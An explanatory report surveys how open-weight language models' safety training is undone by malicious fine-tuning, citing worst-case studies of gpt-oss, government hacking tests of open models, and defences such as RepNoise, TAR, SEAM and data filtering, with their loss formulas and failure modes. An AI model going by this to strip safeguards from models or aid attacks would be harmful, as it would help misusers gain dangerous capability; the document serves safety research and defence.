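The 10% condition in TamperBench is meant to separate a model's willingness to help with harm from its ability to do so. Without it, the test would have exaggerated what a misuser gains. When the team dropped the condition and looked only for the most harmful version, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general-ability test from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with almost anything, but it had lost most of the knowledge and reasoning that might make its compliance dangerous. The harmfulness score can stay high despite this loss because it is based on how specific and convincing an answer is,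 not on whether a recipe in it would work.

MMLU-Pro is a rough but reasonable stand-in for general ability. When a model's score on it fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test.

A model that passes the condition is about as capable after tampering as it was before, but it may never have been capable enough to help with a serious attack, and most of the models in TamperBench were small. How much a misuser gains also depends on the alternatives, such as another open model or a closed model tricked into answering.

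### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model family, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it directly studied what abilities a misuser could gain by retraining it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that testing a model's refusals as released misses the real danger, because a determined attacker will retrain it. They played the attacker, assuming a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch.

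They first removed the refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version, with access to the web, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in computer security.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's internal High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. This probably overstates how useful the closed model is for misuse, since attackers don't always succeed in tricking it. Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half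 when they have ten attempts.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that people rarely write down, and lower on OpenAI's other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average the model did about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could search the web.

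The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison, but seldom by much. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, random variation could explain the differences. It led by a statistically significant margin on a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory work, but the released gpt-oss did too, so retraining wasn't the cause.

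On the questions about creating a threat, gpt-oss as released scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Much of that gain came from removing the refusals, since the model already had the knowledge. Expert biologists still beat the model at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

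Training the model in computer security barely improved its hacking. On hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, the retrained model did slightly better than before, but the improvement was within the margin of error and o3 still scored higher. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through tasks on its own, and extra training in hacking didn't fix these weaknesses.

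Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the models more compute when answering. In biology, taking a majority vote across several answers made no difference. In computer security, none of the additional methods gained more than four percentage points. This limits what a rich attacker could have got from gpt-oss, and it counts a little against Zuckerberg's claim that defenders with more compute will get significantly more intelligence from the same models. But the team tried only a few ways of using compute, on one model, in 2025.

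An attacker can also simply try again. The team fitted a curve to estimate the percentage of professional puzzles that gpt-oss would solve at least once in k attempts:

percentage solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the earlier example, where 100 attempts with p at 0.01 had a 63% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, those 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the chance drops below 10%. The fitted curve for gpt-oss reached 75% after 367 attempts. Someone using his own computers to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk being noticed.

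### What OpenAI concluded, and the limits

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decided the retrained model did not reach High in biology or computer security. The study itself concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open models but did not substantially advance it. Both findings counted in favour of release. The first concerns absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is, and the second concerns marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people can already download.

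The study is unusually demanding, because OpenAI used its own training methods and spent far more effort than most misusers could. It could still have underestimated the worst case, because the training set was fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The models also worked with simple tools, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was judging.

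The comparison with other open models is flawed because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss. The other models' worst-case scores would probably have been higher than the ones reported. If anything, this made gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was, so the flaw favours OpenAI's conclusion less than one might think.

Marginal risk is a weak basis for deciding on a whole series of releases. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. They also thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

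### Government tests of newer models

Most of the newer evidence comes from two government evaluators, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI found only modest progress at first. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was slightly better than an earlier DeepSeek model but still trailed the leading US models.

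By July 2026, open models had become more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes the two institutes' tests of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, just before Moonshot published the weights. NIST explained that the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models used for comparison so that refusals would not hide ability. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to the technology news site TechInformed. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the top US models averaged 76.2%.

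The gap was wider on the most serious outcome, gaining the ability to run any program on the target. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the best US models achieved this 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did.

However, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network. According to The Decoder, the institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, had become the first to finish AISI's simulation of this kind. The simulation had a route deliberately built in for the attacker and no defenders to notice or interrupt the attack, so finishing it doesn't show much about how a model would do against a well-run network.

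Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results show that an open model can now complete the whole attack.

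Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it. A successful attack cost about $42 to run. For this kind of misuse, it hardly matters whether safety training survives retraining, because a misuser can use the model as published.

Closed models are still ahead. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

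### Whether the 2025 conclusion still holds

OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss itself still holds. Misusers can now download much more capable models, so gpt-oss adds even less to what they could do without it.

The gpt-oss results are no longer reassuring about open models in general, at least for computer security. In 2025 gpt-oss could not get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, even after OpenAI had retrained it. A little over a year later, an open model completed an attack on a better-defended simulated network without any retraining. The scores are not directly comparable because the networks differ, and AISI does not use OpenAI's High threshold. But the remaining doubts are mostly about how well such a model would do against active defenders.

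The 2026 results may also understate what a misuser could achieve, because AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, whereas OpenAI had tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. But the OpenAI study suggests that a misuser may gain less from training a model to hack than from waiting for a better one. The weaknesses that limited gpt-oss were general ones, which developers work on for commercial reasons.

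The evidence on biology is less direct, because the tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were about hacking. NIST described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Five months earlier, OpenAI had already decided to treat another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. General ability does not guarantee skill in biology, and the High label was partly a precaution. But open models are now much more capable than those OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, so its 2025 results are no longer good evidence that the best open models are below High in biology. To settle the question, researchers would need to run a new worst-case study, retraining a current open model for biology as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss.

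## Experiments: making safety training hard to undo

A developer who wants refusals to survive malicious fine-tuning can harden the model before releasing it. Hossain and colleagues tested hardened models and found that most failed. Why they failed matters to the argument from compute, because hardening is one of the few ways a developer's extra compute can change the copy that a misuser downloads.

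Simply adding more safety training doesn't work. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama 2 that already refused harmful requests and trained it to refuse 10,000 more. They then fine-tuned both this model and the original on harmful answers, as a misuser would, and had a classifier rate the harmfulness of their replies from 0 to 1. After the mildest attack, the model with the extra training scored 0.75 and the original scored 0.47. After stronger attacks, both scored about 0.75. Rosati and colleagues pointed to evidence that ordinary safety training bypasses the internal patterns behind harmful answers without removing them, so a little fine-tuning brings the harmful answers back.

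They judged a hardened model by four conditions. Corrupting it should take many more training steps than the misuser has the compute to run. It should be about as useful as it was before hardening. It should resist harmful examples that the defender never trained on. Honest users should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks, since that is a major reason for releasing weights.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

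A misuser needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defender can try to deny him either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen hardening methods on this basis, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Anchoring keeps harmful training from making progress, so a model that a fraudster fine-tunes on scam letters still refuses to write them. Self-destruction lets the training proceed but ruins the model's general ability, so the fraudster gets a model that agrees to write scam letters but can no longer write a good letter of any kind.

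Despite their variety, the fifteen methods come down to four formulas, which Zloczower and colleagues call loss templates. A loss is the measure of error that training pushes down. The templates share these symbols:

- θ is the model's weights.
- L_h(θ) is the harmful loss, or how badly the model predicts harmful answers. A low harmful loss means a more harmful model.
- L_c(θ) is the capability loss, or how badly it does on ordinary tasks.
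- L_s(θ) is the safety loss, or how badly it predicts refusals of harmful requests.
- L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ) is the ordinary alignment loss, which keeps the released model both safe and useful.
- D_h is a set of harmful examples and D_c a set of harmless ones.
- α, β and λ are positive numbers with which the defender weights one aim against another.

One template makes safe behaviour stable against small changes:

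L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

Here δ is a change to the model's weights, and Δ is the set of changes the defender is guarding against, usually all those below a certain size. In some methods, δ is instead a change to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The defender looks for the most damaging δ in Δ, then trains the model to behave well despite it. A method called VAA does this with extra emphasis on whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worst. These methods guard only against changes in Δ, and a misuser can keep training the model until the total change falls outside that set.

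Another template tries to remove what the model would need in order to learn harmful behaviour:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the harmful loss. R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations when it processes harmful text. RepNoise, a method proposed by Rosati and colleagues, pushes those activations towards random noise. They found that raising the harmful loss alone mostly changed the model's last layers, and stronger attacks undid the protection. RepNoise changed layers throughout the model, and its protection disappeared when they kept the earliest layers fixed during hardening.

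RepNoise did very well in Rosati and colleagues' own tests. The hardened model scored between 0.08 and 0.13 for harmfulness after attacks that raised the undefended model's score to between 0.47 and 0.74. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 46% to 45%, and it learned harmless tasks as well as before. It also resisted training on kinds of harm left out of the hardening, as long as the examples came from the same collection. But Rosati and colleagues also reported that the defence failed against a different collection of harmful questions and against more forceful training.

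In a look-ahead defence, the defender simulates the attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model on D_h, and R is a penalty on whatever the defender doesn't want to find there. If R penalises a loss of refusals, the defence is a kind of anchoring. It can also serve self-destruction. In CTRAP, the defender simulates one step of harmful training and then teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with nothing but a fixed error symbol.

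The last template has no simulated attacker and ties harm and ability together directly:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

L_couple is low when getting better at D_h makes the model worse at D_c. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), arranges this through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h and g_c be the gradients of the harmful and capability losses, φ the angle between them, and η the size of a training step. When a misuser takes one small step to lower the harmful loss, the capability loss changes by about:

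−η |g_h| |g_c| cos φ

If the two gradients point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and the step improves the model's general ability too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions. The cosine is then negative, the change is positive, and each step towards harm reduces the model's general ability. A short attack might not reduce it enough, so SEAM also raises the harmful loss in advance, which forces the misuser to take more of these steps.

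Like the other three, this formula describes the model near the weights the defender released. Nothing keeps the gradients opposed once someone else starts changing those weights.

### TAR, step by step

The best-known look-ahead defence is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They used it mainly to stop the model from answering expert questions related to biological, chemical and computer weapons, and secondly to protect its refusals. For the first purpose they began with a simple safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on the restricted subject. An attacker can easily undo that safeguard, and the loop that follows is meant to make it last:

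1. The defender copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as a misuser would, for 64 steps.
2. At several points along this simulated attack, the defender measures how much the attacker has recovered.
3. The defender works out how to change the original weights so that the attack would have recovered less. An exact answer would mean tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, which is far too expensive. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, and computes the gradient at the shifted position. Call this gradient g_TR.
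4. The defender computes a second gradient, g_retain, on ordinary text. Following it keeps the model's predictions good and its activations close to what they were.
5. The defender discards the copy, updates the original weights, and starts again with a new simulated attack.

With η again as the step size, and λ_TR and λ_retain as the weights on the two aims, the update is:

θ_new = θ − η (λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain)

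The measure in step 2 mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss high, attacks on the resulting model went badly for the first few steps and then went well. They got better results by maximising entropy, which is highest when the model treats every possible next word as equally likely. After enough rounds, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of its 64 steps.

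The researchers then attacked the finished model with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them. With the best earlier method, the score after the attacks was above 61%. TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

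### What TAR costs

Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight data-centre chips, which a well-equipped university could afford. The method is inefficient, though, because each update requires a whole simulated attack. Biosecurity training took 750 rounds, or about 48,000 steps of simulated attack, to protect a model against real attacks that mostly lasted a few hundred steps. A large developer could afford even a hundred steps of defence for each step of attack, because it trains the defence only once and has already spent far more on pretraining. But Tamirisa and colleagues warned that applying the method to larger models would be computationally challenging.

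The loss of ordinary performance is more serious. In the TAR paper's own tests, accuracy on subjects unrelated to the restricted one fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and the version with protected refusals dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point test of conversation. If honest users' fine-tuning data happens to include some of the restricted material, the model may also get worse at everything, because a failed attack on TAR tends to damage general ability. Fine-tuning on clean data still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity version's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%.

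*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of model more widely and found far larger losses. The updated TAR model for biosecurity solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 74.4% for the original, and 21.1% of a set of programming problems, down from 54.7%. It often produced gibberish in response to innocent questions, such as what microbiology is. It also complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in a general test of refusals, up from 22.2%, so restricting one kind of knowledge had apparently undone some of the original safety training.

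Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which a model can do fairly well even if it can no longer write a coherent solution. A developer who relied on that measure would have thought the defence reduced general ability only moderately, when the loss would have made the model unsuitable for many uses.

### Repeating the published tests

Qi and colleagues also checked whether RepNoise and TAR resist fine-tuning as well as their inventors had reported. They used the inventors' published models and, at first, the inventors' own software. The main difference was that they shuffled the training examples at random, as is usual, and ran each attack five times.

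For RepNoise, the published scores fell within the range of their results. But in two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same attack left the undefended model. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original study. In each case, at least one of the five runs brought the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions back above 60%, close to its level before hardening. The worst run matters most because a misuser who fails once can try again on his own machine.

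Other modest changes had similar effects. Both defences did worse when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the inventors' own, and small adjustments to the training made the attacks on TAR succeed more consistently. Phrasing the test questions as a chat raised the first published TAR model's score from about 25% to over 45%, without any fine-tuning. The restricted knowledge also came back after fine-tuning on text that did not contain it, so much of it must still have been in the weights.

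Tamirisa and colleagues traced some of this to restricted material they had mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge, and to a bug in a widely used program that had kept the order of examples from varying as intended. They cleaned the data, trained new models and revised their results. The new models no longer had the weakness to chat phrasing. They resisted fine-tuning fairly steadily for 500 steps in nearly all of the team's attacks, but by 1,000 steps their resistance varied with the order of the examples, as Qi and colleagues had found.

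Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. The original TAR study averaged over 28 attacks. Twenty of them were variations on a single approach, and the two that most clearly defeated the defence had little weight in the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 28% and two restore it to 70%. The average is 31%, which looks like a success for the defence, but a misuser who finds either of the two attacks has a model that scores 70%.

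A later paper, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), confirms how much luck affected the RepNoise results. It compared RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, in two of the attacks where RepNoise had come out ahead, running each three times. In one attack, RepNoise's harm scores were 16, 44 and 37, and BECON's were 27, 25 and 25 (lower is better). In both attacks, RepNoise beat BECON only on the first run. BECON's average was clearly lower in one attack and about the same in the other, so its main advantage was that a developer could tell in advance roughly how much protection to expect.

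### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence that works at first keeps working if the attacker continues. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then attacked every defended model at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the same harmful examples. At 21 points in each run, they measured the harmfulness score and the model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

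All 72 models ended more harmful than they had been at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. The defences might still have prevented a larger rise, so comparing them with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1, after the strongest attack, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528. In most runs, the defences also did little to delay the rise, which began during the first pass through the examples, as it did without any defence.

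Sometimes the misuser's attack also made the model more capable. Llama 2 defended with Vaccine, an anchoring method like VAA, had a harmfulness score of 0.013 before the strongest attack and 0.393 after it. Its accuracy on the ability tests rose from 45% to 54%.

VAA on a model called Zephyr was the clearest exception. Its harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069, whatever the strength of the attack. But the defence had already lowered the model's accuracy to 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr, and after the strongest attack it was 37.8%.

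In other runs the attack succeeded but made the model less capable. In the strongest attack on Qwen3 with VAA, the harmfulness score reached 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would achieve on most of the questions. The attack fails if the misuser keeps only the final version, but he could have saved an earlier one. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but when it was used on Zephyr, accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1% while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. A fraudster would probably accept that loss of accuracy.

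Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR, SEAM or any method that works by removing harmful information. They ran each attack once, with a single collection of harmful examples, so chance may have affected individual runs. The ability test had only 600 questions, and the team had also used it to choose the settings for four of the defences. The attacks were limited to three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might have failed later. Even so, the pattern across four models and six defences is hard to attribute to chance, and the attack was just ordinary harmful fine-tuning continued for longer.

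### Can the defender out-train the attacker?

It seems that a defender with more compute could prepare a model for longer attacks, and some experiments support this. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks in TAR from 8 to 64 steps and found that training against longer ones produced a model that resisted attacks for longer. They described this as a way to exchange compute for robustness. They also patched a known weakness by adding to the simulation a kind of attack that had broken earlier versions. Accuracy on the restricted questions after that attack then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

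PATCHER, a defence from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, is the most direct attempt to scale this up. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how the defender runs a long simulated attack, records the total shift in the weights, and then trains the model to behave safely with that shift added. PATCHER needs fewer simulated attacks than TAR because it uses the same shift for up to 1,000 updates, while TAR needs a new attack for each one. In the main experiments, the defender ran 15 simulated attacks of 300 steps each, a total of 4,500 steps. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 for TAR. Running the attack and the defence in parallel on more chips cut PATCHER's time to about 1.5 hours.

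The extra compute improved protection. In one test, the attack used harmful examples from the same collection the defender had used. After the attack, a small Qwen model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety training, and 91.2% with TAR. Most of the improvement came from lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps.

Beyond that the gains shrank. According to the researchers, the simulated and real attacks use different examples and so move the weights in different directions, and the longer the simulation runs, the less it resembles the real attack. Consistent with this, when the attacker's examples came from another source, PATCHER's figure on the same test rose to 71.4%, only slightly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER also gave less protection as the attacker used more examples.

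This is a problem for the argument that more compute favours defenders. A developer could simulate attacks for much longer than any of these teams did, but the defence is limited by not knowing which attack to expect, and more compute doesn't fix that. Zloczower and colleagues concluded that a durable defence cannot rely on out-training the attacker, because the defender has to settle on one set of weights before the attacker decides how long to train. Their argument would be much weaker if someone found a defence that withstood kinds of training the developer hadn't simulated. PATCHER's partial success suggests some room for progress, at least on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

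### What a higher cost is worth

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence offering limited, clearly stated protection may still be useful. They compare hardened models to burglar-resistant safes, some of which are rated to resist an expert with common tools for only 15 minutes. That delay is valuable to a safe's owner because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but nobody is coming to stop a misuser who is fine-tuning a model at home.

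A higher cost would still deter some people, perhaps a teenager with an afternoon and a single graphics card, but not a criminal group that expects to earn millions. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that a misuser would not spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, because for that much money they could train their own model without safeguards. The cost of pretraining therefore limits how expensive any defence of this kind can make misuse, and the defences so far fall far short of that limit.

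In practice the limit is lower, because the misuser can choose another model. Suppose that undoing the safeguards on a hardened model costs $10,000, and that corrupting an equally capable model without hardening costs $100. The misuser will take the second model, so the hardening adds nothing to his costs. Hardening helps only if the hardened model is clearly better than the alternatives, or if most developers harden theirs. Someone may also pay the $10,000 once and share the corrupted model, so that others only have to download it.

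The cost may fall for other reasons too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that misusers may have a model that can do the engineering for them. Getting round a safeguard would then depend less on their skill, and the remaining cost would be mostly computing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can also influence its behaviour without changing the weights, at much lower cost.

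Hardening is easier to justify as protection against accidents, such as a clinic weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the clinic's records. Qi and colleagues count this kind of protection as real progress, provided that developers don't present it as security against determined attackers. Hardening may also help developers legally. Tamirisa and colleagues note that developers have a duty under American law to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and that a developer may be liable if anyone can easily adapt its model for serious harm.

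The inventors of these defences don't claim that the defences alone make open release safe. Rosati and colleagues wrote that RepNoise would supplement other defences rather than replace them, partly because it did nothing to stop people from tricking the model with prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues took a similar view of TAR, which they expected to raise the initial cost to an attacker, though they thought attackers could eventually get round it.

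## Experiments: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Malicious fine-tuning takes little compute because safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make the model willing to answer. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. The attacker can still make the model willing to answer, but it will answer badly. To get good answers, he also has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

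### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the training data between them. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers and examples of instructions.

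The team wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team removed those that scored above a threshold.

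The word search alone cleared about 92% of the web documents, so only the remaining 8% or so went through the slower second stage. The whole filter added less than 1% to training compute.

A "strong" version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. A "weak" version did the same with the web documents but used both stages on the final mixture, removing 4.96% of it.

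### What the filtered models knew

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing. To reduce this problem, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the team presented each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

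| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Without answer options to choose from, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still beat guessing by 9 or 10 points, perhaps because the options gave clues. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. But the unfiltered model was weak, because the team had stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. Filtering therefore had fairly little knowledge to remove.

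### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers like the ones they had removed. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below that of the unfiltered model. They also tested an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it deals with a forbidden subject. That model's score returned to the unprotected level after a small part of the same training. Even fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on risky biology. Filtering therefore protects well against users accidentally restoring dangerous knowledge through harmless fine-tuning.

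Casper told the University of Oxford's news service that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The results don't fully support this, because the scores did rise. EleutherAI's blog post on the work, *Deep Ignorance*, more cautiously calls the filtered models resistant rather than robust, and expresses hope that resistance will be enough against people who lack good data.

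The attack was long by the standards of this research, but it used only about one token for every 1,800 used in pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write that one such run costs about $50 in computing and is enough to restore the lost performance, although O'Brien and colleagues saw only a partial recovery.

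O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP project, which produced both the questions and the collection of papers, cost more than $200,000, and assembling material on real weapons would take rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure how much worse an attacker would do with a poorer collection.

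### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An attacker may be able to put the missing knowledge in a filtered model's prompt instead of retraining the model. The team had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when they saw only the question, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

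O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits what the model adds. This argument is weaker for a novice, who may need someone to explain the paper, and for models that search the web by themselves. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences held against fine-tuning and an abstract used together.

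### Unlearning

A developer who has already pretrained a model can try unlearning, which takes far less compute than pretraining again on filtered data. But fine-tuning can quickly bring the knowledge back, even with newer methods. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor the earlier ones it tested withstood fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) beat seven other methods at forgetting on one test, but its forgetting also weakened when the model was retrained on the forgotten material. The developer could repeat the unlearning each time with little compute, but only on copies it controls, not on one a misuser has downloaded.

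*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared a model that had unlearned some material with one trained without it. The paper's unlearning method slowed the return of the knowledge more than several competing methods did, but less than leaving the material out of training.

The likely reason is that the knowledge was never removed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concluded that current methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it. It cites experiments in which training a model on independent facts brought back the forgotten ones, much as happened with TAR. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and further training easily restores them. The paper's method alters the minor patterns instead, and less of the knowledge returned.

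### Later tests of filtering

Later experiments agree that filtering works before anyone tampers with the model, and that the effect grows with the model's size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. To express the damage as lost compute, they used a ratio:

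slowdown = C / C₀(ℓ)

Here C is the compute spent on training the filtered model, ℓ is its loss on medical text, and C₀(ℓ) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model therefore did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

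A model trained on data with medical content filtered out can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

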